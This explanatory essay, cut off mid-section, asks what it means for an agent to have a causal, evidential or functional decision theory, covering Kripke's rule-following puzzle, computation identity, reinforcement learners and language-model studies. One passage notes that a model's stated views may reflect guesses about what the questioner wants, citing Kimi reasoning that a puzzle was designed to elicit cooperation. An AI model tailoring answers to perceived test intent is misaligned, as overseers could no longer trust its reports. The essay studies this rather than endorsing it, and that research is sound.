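In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, published a puzzle that challenges conscious application. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defines a rule called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past additions fit quus as well as plus. When she first meets 68 + 57, what fact about her makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that fits what she always meant by "plus"? She can't settle it by saying that she learned to add by counting, because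 the same doubt applies to what she meant by "count".

The rule-following problem also applies to decision theories. Let "quausal" decision theory be the rule of choosing by CDT when no more than $10 million is at stake and by EDT otherwise. If Carl has never considered a larger sum, his choices and calculations fit quausal decision theory as well as they fit CDT. He can reply that he has always told himself to look at the effects of his acts, but he has used those words only finitely many times, so what he meant by them is open to the same doubt.

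Quausal decision theorists are an exotic case, but people often decide by asking themselves an ambiguous question, "What will I get if I do this?" The "if" can mean "if I learn that I do this" or "if I bring it about that I do this". In cases without predictors or lesions, the two readings give the same answer. Someone could therefore ask herself the original question for decades without there being any fact about whether she meant it evidentially or causally. Her conscious thoughts would not settle which she meant, and neither would her choices.

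Kripke makes two objections to the obvious reply that Carl's rule is the one he is disposed to follow. The first is that our dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. The second is that we are also disposed to make mistakes. Evan, who does the same calculations as Carl but misreads labels, is disposed to take one box. If his rule were whatever he is disposed to do, his misreading would be part of the rule and he could never make a mistake in following it.

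The causal-role version does better. The mechanism in Carl that multiplies payoffs by probabilities has no part that checks whether the payoff is above $10 million, and a quausal decision theorist would need one. This is a fact about Carl today, even if he never faces a payoff that large. Kripke would answer that mechanisms are finite and break down too, and that we can't tell a breakdown from normal working unless we already know what the mechanism is supposed to compute. That is a fair objection, but it applies equally to pocket calculators, and for most purposes it is enough if Carl follows CDT as definitely as a calculator adds.

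Tilda's table fares worse, because it simply stops. Beyond its last entry, nothing in her favours CDT over the quausal rule.

| Version of the internal reading | Lookup table | Kripke's puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious application | Tilda lacks CDT | The agent's thoughts don't settle which rule she follows |
| Causal role | Tilda lacks CDT | The mechanism settles it, given a view of what counts as a breakdown |
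| Computation | Tilda has CDT | The rule stays open wherever the process gives no output |

### Why FDT needs to know who else is computing

The question of what it takes for an agent to have a decision theory arises for all three theories, but FDT raises a further question because its formula includes the agent's decision function *F*. To apply CDT, Carl has to know what his act would cause, whereas an agent applying FDT has to know what else would be different if *F* had a different output, which depends on what else computes *F*.

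Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence". The outputs of their two calculators depend in this way on the sum they both compute, and so does what a scribe copies from one of them. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on anything they share. An FDT agent needs a graph of such dependencies before she can decide, just as a CDT agent needs a graph of causes.

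The psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss, shows how much turns on this. An agent and her twin, who reasons as she does, choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because this earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Now take an FDT agent who gives probability *s* to her twin's computing the same function as she does. Otherwise, she thinks, the twin cooperates with probability *r* whatever she does. Her expected payoffs are:

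- Cooperating: *s* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *s*) × *r* × $1,000,000
- Defecting: $1,000 + (1 − *s*) × *r* × $1,000,000

The last terms are the same, so she should cooperate if *s* is more than one in a thousand. But if no fact settles whether the twin computes her function, it isn't clear what *s* is the probability of.

The relation can also hold across generations. In a case from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist, even miserably. So under FDT he should have children if his father's deliberation counts as the same computation as his own, and he shouldn't if it doesn't.

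Yudkowsky and Soares aren't clear about how alike two processes have to be to count as computing the same function. They describe a decision function as a collection of rules and methods, which sounds like an algorithm. But they also allow the two calculators to differ in design. In that case only the pairing of inputs with outputs matters, and a table of FDT's answers would count as computing an FDT agent's function.

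### Two calculators

FDT needs there to be a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land, which prints a minus sign only where we would expect none. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator prints 7336 and the foreign one prints –7336. Perhaps the foreigners use the sign as we do, and their machine computes the sum and then negates it. Or perhaps the sign marks a positive number in their notation, and the two machines run the same algorithm. The wiring is the same either way. MacAskill concludes that there are only two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret them. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her, so under FDT she should take one box on one interpretation and two on another.

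The reversed sign doesn't fully show this. Suppose the predictor's computer prints "two" when the simulated agent takes one box, and the predictor knows to read it that way. If *F* had a different output, the printout would be different too, whatever we take the word "two" to mean. The agent only needs to know that the printout varies with her choice. MacAskill expects the same difficulty to affect any account of when one process depends on another, and he gives a second argument for this. Most accounts of computation match physical states with formal ones, and the states of a complicated process can be matched in many ways. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's decision function, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output, and that change might matter far more than the million dollars.

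The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had pushed this line of thought much further. Putnam argued that almost any object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* uses a rock as the example. If the automaton goes from state A to state B and back, we can label the rock's successive physical states A, B and A. Searle similarly claimed that his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

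Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, replies that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, so labelling what the system happened to do is not enough. For every rule of the form "from state A, go to state B", the system must be one that would go into the state labelled B if it were in the state labelled A, even if that situation never arises. To implement a computation whose state has 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, a system must be set up to respond correctly in all 10^1000 possible states, and walls are not set up that way.

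Chalmers grants that one system implements many computations and that none of them is *the* computation it performs, but he says that whether it implements any particular one is an objective matter. On this account, it is a fact about MacAskill's foreign calculator that it adds in an unusual notation, and also that it works out negatives in the usual one. The economy also becomes very unlikely to match the agent's decision function by accident if that function is at all complicated and the match has to include its inner workings.

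This is a good answer to the claim that there are no facts about computation. But a person implements thousands of computations, so a functional decision theorist still has to choose which one counts as her function. A coarse description that only pairs a few inputs with two possible acts will match many unrelated processes, while one that includes the steps of her reasoning will match hardly any predictors. MacAskill points out that a predictor might use nationality alone, if Scots tended to take one box and the English two. That predictor runs nothing like the agent's algorithm, so under FDT the agent should apparently take both boxes, and MacAskill thinks FDT then loses much of its original appeal.

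Computer scientists have similar difficulty saying when two programs use the same algorithm. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) gives the example of mergesort and quicksort, which both sort a list but by different steps. Programs that differ only trivially count as the same algorithm, but the book concedes that there is "something subjective" about which differences are trivial. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation captures the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm".

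### Similarity, or a mapping the agent can use

FDT also needs an account of how one algorithm would change if a different one did, because the agent's twin may be only similar to her and a predictor's model may be imperfect. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 attack on FDT by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, centres on this problem. He first considers using ordinary probabilities, so that the agent estimates what the other algorithm will do given what hers does. He says this turns FDT into a form of EDT. If the predictor looks only for a gene correlated with two-boxing, learning that her algorithm takes one box is evidence that she lacks the gene, and she would take one box for the wrong reason.

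Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help either. Suppose an algorithm checks whether a person has a lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of what that algorithm did, so under this rule she would abstain, even though the case hardly differs from the original smoking lesion. FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity that doesn't rest on correlations between outputs or on irrelevant resemblances, such as making similar jokes. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it's obvious that no such measure is privileged.

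There is at least one measure of roughly this type. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, considers rules for rewriting programs that never change what any program computes, such as a rule for adding a comment. A chain of these rules can turn any program into any other that computes the same function. The distance between the two programs is the complexity of the most complex rule in the chain, using the chain that makes this as low as possible. A single rule could swap the two programs, but its description would have to include enough information to pick them out. The measure does not depend on correlations. But it covers only programs that agree on every input, which an agent and an imperfect twin do not. Doubrovinski also proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate the distance even roughly, so an FDT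 agent could not use it.

A variant known as pragmatic FDT appeared in July 2026, a few days after Bentham's Bulldog's essay and partly in answer to it. It avoids the question of when two algorithms are really the same. The agent goes through four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected value. This is her baseline.
2. She looks for processes in the world that probably match her own way of deciding. A match is a reversible mapping that relabels inputs and outputs, so that the other process yields the relabelled version of whatever hers yields.
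3. For each possible match, she finds the rule for choosing that would be best if the other process followed the same rule. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that the world otherwise behaves as it does in the baseline.
4. She adopts the best of these rules if it beats the baseline. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

For MacAskill's calculators, the mapping keeps the inputs the same and reverses the sign of the output, and nobody has to decide what the foreigners mean by the sign. A mapping can also cover only the inputs that matter. This excludes the US economy, because nobody has found a mapping between it and a person's decisions that the person could exploit.

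In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks box B is 50 per cent likely to be full. Her baseline is to take both boxes, which is worth $501,000. She is also 80 per cent sure that the predictor runs a perfect simulation of her. Taking only box B is then worth 0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $500,000 = $900,000, so she does that.

But the result depends on how confident she initially is that the box is full. Suppose she is 99.95 per cent sure, perhaps because she expects to take one box. Her baseline is then worth $1,000,500 and taking one box only $999,900, so by step 4 she takes both. Expecting to take one box can therefore lead her to take both. One could repair this by evaluating both acts on the assumption that the match is probably real, which lowers the value of two-boxing to $200,900. The procedure as stated, however, compares each new rule with the baseline.

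The agent finds matches by ordinary methods. Exact copies are easy to recognise, as is the same code running on two computers. With less familiar processes, she can try many inputs and look for one on which the two give different outputs. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can run randomised trials to find out whether the predictions follow people's decision processes or only something correlated with them. A gene doesn't change when a person learns to decide differently, so it doesn't match her decision process, and she takes both boxes even if the gene accompanies two-boxing 99.9 per cent of the time.

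This is a partial answer to Bentham's Bulldog. If someone changes how the agent decides before the predictor makes its prediction, and the prediction changes too, that shows more than a correlation, without anyone having to measure how similar two algorithms are. But trials cover only finitely many inputs, so two processes that have always agreed may diverge on the next one, as plus and quus do. On this view, what the agent should do also depends on how good she is at finding mappings. Two people with the same desires, facing the same predictor, may rightly choose differently because one has found a mapping that the other missed. Pragmatic FDT allows this, which is awkward for anyone who wanted FDT to give one correct answer to each problem.

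Schwarz suggests that the agent could more simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A* in this problem", instead of supposing that a mathematical function has a different output. Such agents are possible, so she no longer has to imagine anything impossible. She also doesn't have to know who else runs her algorithm, since she can consider directly how a predictor treats people who choose *A*. This change brings FDT close to the behavioural reading, because Tilda and Carl are equally the kind of agent who takes both boxes. The agent must still avoid treating the supposition as mere evidence, or she will abstain from smoking as an EDT agent does.

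### Does the trouble spread to CDT and EDT?

There is often a fairly definite answer to whether an agent has a given theory in the causal-role sense. Carl's estimate of how likely the box is to be full either stays the same as he considers each act or changes. But for people who use rules of thumb and an ambiguous "if", there may be no answer until they have thought about a predictor, and perhaps not even then. This vagueness affects all three theories equally.

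FDT seems vaguer than its rivals about what it recommends, though Abram Demski, who defends FDT, disputes this in comments on MacAskill's essay. He points out that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. He adds that if the physical world is fundamentally mathematical, imagining a different act means imagining a different mathematical fact, so CDT needs impossible suppositions too. EDT has trouble when the agent is a program that can prove what it will do, because the agent then has no conditional probabilities for its other acts. Demski also suggests that the dependencies in FDT might be subjective, as many theorists take probabilities to be. He grants that FDT's indeterminacy is a big challenge and that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

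Bentham's Bulldog replies, following Schwarz, that a CDT agent can imagine taking one box without imagining anything impossible. She imagines deciding on one box and taking it, and holds fixed only what her act doesn't cause. This seems right for people, who can't deduce their own choices from the laws of physics. Demski's argument is stronger for a program that can read and analyse its own code, and such a program would have difficulties under any of the three theories.

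An ordinary case like the twin prisoner's dilemma requires more of an FDT agent than of an EDT or CDT agent. An EDT agent needs to know how often twins choose alike, and a CDT agent needs to know only that neither twin's choice affects the other's. Both can agree with MacAskill that nothing settles whether the twins run the same algorithm and still know what to do. An FDT agent who agreed with him would have no value for *s*, and so could not choose between cooperating and defecting.

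## How to find out which decision theory an agent has

To find out whether an agent has CDT, EDT or FDT, one can watch what she chooses, ask for her reasons, or change the problem and see whether her choice changes. Watching alone won't distinguish Carl, who calculates his answers, from Tilda, who looks up the same answers in a table. Asking them might, if they know how they choose and report it honestly. Researchers have tried these methods on people and on machines, but the results are hard to interpret.

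### What people choose and what they say

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment in which 40 Princeton students played Newcomb's problem for points at the end of a session of computer games. One box held 20 points. The second held 250 if a program that had supposedly analysed the student's earlier choices had predicted that she would take only that box. Sixty-five per cent of the students took only the second box.

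One-boxing fits both EDT and FDT. It counts against CDT only if the student wanted nothing but points and believed that her choice couldn't affect the program's prediction. Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma games, from the same research, give some reason to doubt that both conditions held. Students cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 16 per cent when they knew that the other player had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know.

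A CDT agent who cared only about her own points would defect in all three cases. An EDT agent might cooperate only when she doesn't know the other student's choice, because her own choice is then evidence of what a similar student will do. The change from case to case fits EDT better than CDT. But Shafir and Tversky attribute it to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the other player without really believing it. If that is right, the students' choices resemble those of a CDT agent who believes she can influence the other player, and asking the students about this belief wouldn't help, since they would deny it. Some students who cooperated when they knew the other had cooperated may just have been returning a favour.

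In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39 per cent of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31 per cent towards taking one, with the rest undecided or giving some other answer. This is evidence only of their stated views. A philosopher may think two-boxing rational and still take one box when facing a real predictor, and we can't tell from the one-boxers' answers whether they favour EDT, FDT or something else. The figures bear most directly on the normative reading, since they show which acts philosophers believe are rational. But those beliefs could be wrong, because a standard can be correct even if everyone rejects it.

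### Mechanised causal graphs

Shafir and Tversky learned more by varying what the students knew than they could have from any single game. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) presents a way to work out which variations matter.

An ordinary causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In Newcomb's problem the variables are the agent's decision *D*, the prediction *P* and the payoff *U*. Arrows run from *D* to *U* and from *P* to *U*, because the money depends on both. Nothing in this graph explains why the prediction tends to match the decision. A mechanised graph therefore adds a second variable for each of the first three, which represents how that variable comes to have its value. For *D* this is the agent's policy, for *P* it is the predictor's way of making the forecast,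 and for *U* it is the rule for paying out. The forecast depends on what kind of agent the predictor is dealing with, so there is an arrow from the policy to the predictor's method. The policy can then affect the payoff by two routes:

- policy → decision → payoff
- policy → predictor's method → prediction → payoff

The theories differ in where they enter this graph. If E[U | …] is the expected payoff given whatever follows the bar, their formulas for Newcomb's problem are:

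- CDT: E[U | do(D = d)]
- EDT: E[U | D = d]
- FDT: E[U | do(policy = p)]

A CDT agent imagines setting her decision from outside, which cuts the arrow from policy to decision. The prediction stays the same, so she takes both boxes. An EDT agent treats her decision as evidence about her policy, and therefore about the prediction, so she takes one box. An FDT agent imagines changing the policy itself, which changes the payoff through both her decision and the prediction, so she also takes one box.

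CDT and EDT agents take their observations as given when they decide, but an FDT agent does not. MacDermott and colleagues call choosing a policy without taking one's observations as given "updatelessness". They show that updatelessness alone explains why an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent and full. An updateless version of CDT would leave it too.

The twin prisoner's dilemma separates updateless CDT from FDT. The agent and her twin run copies of the same source code. An agent who follows updateless CDT imagines a physical change to her own copy, which leaves her twin's policy the same, so she defects. An agent who follows FDT imagines that the code itself yields a different policy wherever it runs, which changes her twin's policy too, so she cooperates.

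Combining the two distinctions gives six theories, some of which are hard to tell apart. Updateless EDT leads to the same choices as FDT in Newcomb's problem, the transparent boxes and the twin dilemma. In the same three problems, ordinary EDT leads to the same choices as a version of FDT that takes observations into account.

### Changing the predictor

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish decision theories by what each theory calculates. They don't test any agents, but their graph suggests a way to do so. An experimenter could change the predictor's method, tell the agent about the change, and keep the money the same.

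| Set-up | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor models the agent's policy | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| The predictor tosses a coin | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| The predictor checks for a gene that accompanies one-boxing | Two boxes | One box | Two boxes |
| The predictor models the policy, and the agent sees both boxes full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |

(The EDT agent in the third row has no other way of telling whether she has the gene.)

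A sequence like this is more informative than the same number of unrelated problems, because the agent's desires and most of her beliefs stay the same throughout. For example, a CDT agent who takes one box because she thinks taking both is greedy will still take one when the predictor tosses a coin, which shows that her choice didn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. But a CDT agent who believes her choice causes the prediction would switch to two boxes, as an EDT agent would. To expose that belief, the experimenter would need a separate test, such as the bet about a stranger's box.

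These experiments reveal more of the agent's dispositions, but they don't directly show that the result is an internal fact about the agent. The three formulas describe calculations, which suggests an internal fact, but the experimenter still records only choices, and Tilda would make all the right ones if her table had entries for coins and genes. The behavioural reading can therefore make full use of the experiments. They support the internal reading only indirectly, because a short calculation is a more likely explanation of a long run of correct shifts than an enormous table. Testing the internal reading directly would require changing something in the agent rather than the predictor, for instance whatever state in Carl represents the chance that the box is full, which Tilda lacks.

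FDT is a further difficulty because the experimenter needs to know what the agent believes. MacDermott and colleagues compare how agents could learn the information each theory's formula uses. An EDT agent can watch people like herself play and record what they get. A CDT agent needs a randomised trial in which players are assigned acts that the predictor can't foresee. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn from experiments what would happen if the code yielded a different policy. An agent who takes two boxes in the third row may be a CDT agent, or an FDT agent who believes the gene contains no copy of her reasoning. An agent who takes one box may be an EDT agent, or an FDT agent who mistakenly believes the gene does contain a copy.

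### An agent with an overseer

So far, the decision theory has belonged to a single agent who wants money. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that wants only a high score from an overseer, who wants the money. The overseer calculates the score as the expected value of what the agent has done. Both therefore need a decision theory, the agent to maximise its score and the overseer to calculate it.

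Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual sums and a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time. In one version, the overseer sees how much money the agent has made before giving the score, so the score depends only on the money, whatever decision theory the overseer holds. In this version, a CDT agent takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one.

In the other version, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An overseer who uses EDT will score the two acts as follows:

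- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

Now even a CDT agent takes one box, because taking one box causes the overseer to give it a higher score. If the overseer uses CDT instead, two-boxing always scores $1,000 more, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Choices fit, if the overseer sees the money | Choices fit, if the overseer sees only the act |
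|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | EDT | CDT | EDT |
| EDT | CDT | EDT | CDT |

Oesterheld proves that this holds for any single decision in which the overseer's estimate depends only on the act or only on what the overseer observes of the world. Whether it holds when the estimate depends on both is still an open question.

The same could happen to a person. If Carl's employer paid him a bonus equal to the evidential expected value of each choice, he would take one box every time while still accepting CDT. An observer who thought he wanted the money in the boxes would conclude that he had EDT, while one who knew about the bonus would conclude that he had CDT and wanted the bonus. So on the behavioural reading, which theory an agent has depends on what it wants. On the internal reading, we have to decide what counts as part of the agent, because Carl reasons by CDT but his employer does the calculation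 that explains why he leaves the $1,000.

### What trial and error leads to

Oesterheld's agent already understands its situation. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines agents that have to learn by trial and error. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding its acts, and many such programs keep a running estimate of the reward each act brings.

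In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy, which is its probability *p* of taking one box, but not the particular act that it will pick. The average rewards are:

- One box: 10*p*
- Two boxes: 10*p* + 5

A learner that always took one box would earn 10 a round, and one that always took both would earn 5. But if the learner takes one box 90 per cent of the time, it earns an average of 9 in the rounds where it takes one box and 14 in the rounds where it takes both, so it begins to take both more often. As *p* falls, both averages fall, but taking both boxes still earns 5 more. If the learner settles at all, it settles on always taking both.

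Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner keeps trying every act, comes to estimate the rewards accurately and increasingly favours the best-looking act, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if every act it selects is at least as good as the alternatives, given that the agent has that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable, but a learner that stops experimenting early can still get stuck on it, because it never finds out that taking both boxes would pay more.

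Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man can spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death predicts the man's policy and goes where he expects to find him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the city that currently looks safer can't keep to this policy, because whichever city it favours becomes the more dangerous one and it switches again.

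A learner that settles on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem doesn't necessarily have CDT. Its choices fit CDT, but it need not represent causes at all. It may settle on two boxes because of how it experiments. When it departs from its usual policy to try taking both, the predictor has still prepared for that usual policy, so the trial shows the effect of the act rather than the results of following a two-boxing policy. This is in effect the randomised trial that a CDT agent needs.

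The same learner would end up one-boxing if the predictor instead forecast each act with fixed accuracy, because one-boxing would then earn more on average. In an early experiment of this kind, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), standard learners learned to make the choice with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learners that attach values to whole policies instead of acts come to choose as EDT recommends. An observer who saw only the finished behaviour could therefore attribute to the learner something that was due to its training.

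Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that evaluates whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is an approach to uncertainty for agents that sometimes have no basis for assigning probabilities. Where that happens, the agent considers a set of possible situations and judges each policy by the worst of them. In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is *α*, the expected payoffs are:

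- Always one box: 10*α*
- Always two boxes: 10(1 − *α*) + 1

Taking one box and taking both have equal expected payoffs when the predictor is 55 per cent accurate. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when accuracy was higher than this and both when it was lower, which is the best policy in each case.

Aryal and colleagues argue that the agent does this for the correct reason, whereas an EDT agent would do it for a wrong one, but they didn't run EDT or CDT agents for comparison. The experiment can't show the agent's reason anyway. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to be cautious about, and any agent that picked the policy with the best average payoff would have behaved identically.

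The caution did matter in another experiment, with two slot machines. In some worlds the machine that usually paid better also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were like this, an ordinary Bayesian agent that began almost sure of being in a safe world had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, against 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median shortfall from the best possible result of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. This experiment has no predictor, so the differences between CDT, EDT and FDT are irrelevant. But an agent's way of handling unknown probabilities also affects what it does in Newcomb's problem if it isn't sure how good the predictor is, and an observer could easily confuse that with the agent's decision theory.

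### Asking language models

Language models are convenient subjects because they can answer hundreds of decision problems and write out their reasoning. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems, now known as DTBench. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of its 537 questions have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. The other 130 probe the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. Anthropic reported in its 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to EDT.

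This is weaker evidence about the models' theories than it seems, because few of the questions separate EDT from FDT. Emery Cooper went through the attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. She considered 16 of them confounded, and EDT and FDT recommend the same answer to 13 of the other 17. One confounded question is whether an AI assistant must warn its user when it notices that her program will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but someone could give it just because they think users don't need such warnings.

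In an informal poll, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the leading models all said they would take one box and smoke. ("Thirder" refers to an unrelated puzzle about probability.) On the usual account of the smoking lesion, that combination rules out CDT and EDT. It fits FDT, but it also fits an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million, a pattern that has no name.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and varied a score for how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They sampled each decision ten times. Six of the models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, completing the switch between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its highest rate of cooperation, 70 per cent, at a score of 80, and never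 cooperated at 100.

The models' written reasoning mostly matched these choices. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as a CDT agent would. In the models that cooperated, the argument that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases. These models mostly didn't mention concern for the other player's welfare, so kindness is unlikely to explain their cooperation.

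But Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score came from. Sometimes it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which carry no information about how the other player decides, so an EDT agent who understood this would ignore the score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when it was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised it as noise, but even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when it was 100. These models wrote like evidential reasoners but were responding partly to the word "similarity", and this became clear only when the set-up changed.

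### Does a model's stated theory match its choices?

The best evidence on this comes from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 research note. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, and then asked for its opinions. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers at a time to each prompt, scored each answer by how it would do against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Defectors always beat the average in a group that contained both choices, so Kimi learned to defect.

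Kimi's stated views also shifted towards CDT, although no training prompt mentioned decision theory. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. In 20 attempts before training, it never said that cooperating with a twin was irrational, and afterwards it said so 18 times.

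Choices and stated theory are therefore connected, at least in this model, but only loosely. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where FDT is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the twin dilemma, the trained Kimi answered no all 20 times, although most of the forum recommends cooperating. A model's statements can also reflect a guess about what the questioner wants. In one transcript from the start of training, one reason Kimi gave for cooperating was that puzzles like this are often designed to elicit cooperation.

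Even a model that sincerely applied EDT might defect against its twin. The note points out that this depends on what the model believes about itself. If it knows that it always makes the same choice in this game, but not which, then cooperating is proof that its twin cooperates, and it should cooperate. If it has measured its own behaviour and knows that it cooperates exactly half the time, its choice tells it nothing new about the twin, and it should defect. Suppose instead that it considers every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Choosing to cooperate raises its estimate of the twin's rate to two thirds, and choosing to defect lowers it to one third. The expected scores are:

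- Cooperate: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3
- Defect: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

So it should defect here too, and an observer who took this for CDT would be wrong.

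## A decision theory as a standard for judging acts

Experiments can show how students or language models choose, and perhaps how they reason, but not whether they choose well. On the normative reading, a decision theory is only about choosing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes CDT this way, as the view that an account of rational choice must use causality to identify what makes a choice rational. That view could be true even if nobody had ever followed it. By CDT's standard, Carl and Dora both choose rationally in Newcomb's problem, though they arrive at their choices differently, while Evan chooses wrongly because he misreads the labels.

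### Criterion and procedure

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses chess to explain the difference between a standard and a way of meeting it. The standard is checkmate, because that decides who wins, but a beginner who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing out the queen too early.

In an online exchange in 2019, the researcher Ben Garfinkel gave separate names to the two things that people call CDT:

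- R_CDT is a criterion of rationality: a decision is rational only if making it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- P_CDT is a decision procedure: take only those acts that are rational according to R_CDT.

Garfinkel's impression was that philosophers who talk about CDT mostly mean R_CDT, while people in AI safety mostly mean P_CDT. The difference matters because someone who accepts R_CDT can have good reason not to follow P_CDT. Suppose somebody offers Carl a pill that would make him a one-boxer, a day before the predictor studies him. He should take the pill according to R_CDT, just as he should sign a contract to take one box. The next day he will take one box, which is irrational according to R_CDT, and he will almost certainly get the million.

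MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares treat FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT, although they mostly write about how much "FDT agents" get. That focus would make FDT a claim about the best procedure, with acts judged only by whether they conform to it, whereas CDT and EDT judge acts directly. But Yudkowsky and Soares also present FDT as a "normative principle for action". Rob Bensinger, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Garfinkel that researchers there mainly want a criterion. He said they named the theory "functional" rather than "algorithmic" partly because it concerns what an agent does, whatever steps lead her to do it. By that standard, Tilda would be perfectly rational if her table listed FDT's answers. Bensinger added that causal decision theorists write procedures too. CDT's original formulation didn't clearly settle what to do in Death in Damascus,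 so Joyce and Frank Arntzenius proposed step-by-step methods that they thought captured the idea behind it.

FDT can therefore be a criterion. Garfinkel stated one for theories of this family, on which an act is rational only if an agent would choose it by following whichever procedure produces the most expected value over a lifetime. This criterion competes with R_CDT because the two disagree about whether taking both boxes is rational.

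Which agents to build is a separate question. The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls work on it *constructive decision theory*, as distinct from normative work on how agents should choose and descriptive work on how they do choose. Someone who accepts R_CDT may want to build agents that don't meet it. Suppose she is programming two robots to play the twin prisoner's dilemma and wants both to do well. Two cooperators do far better than two defectors, so by R_CDT she should make both cooperate. But neither robot, when deciding for itself, can affect what the other does, so by R_CDT each should defect. Garfinkel, who gave a similar example, tentatively thought that supporters of different criteria would agree on most design questions.

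Bentham's Bulldog insists that only the normative question belongs to decision theory, and that desirable dispositions and the programming of AI are other subjects. One critic replied that this is tendentious and that he is defining his way to victory. The accusation is fair if he means the definition to refute FDT. FDT's defenders usually think the best procedure determines which acts are rational. This is already a claim about rationality, and a definition can't show it is false.

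### From poor results to a false criterion

The performance argument usually starts from how well agents do and ends with a verdict on a criterion. Garfinkel set out the steps it needs:

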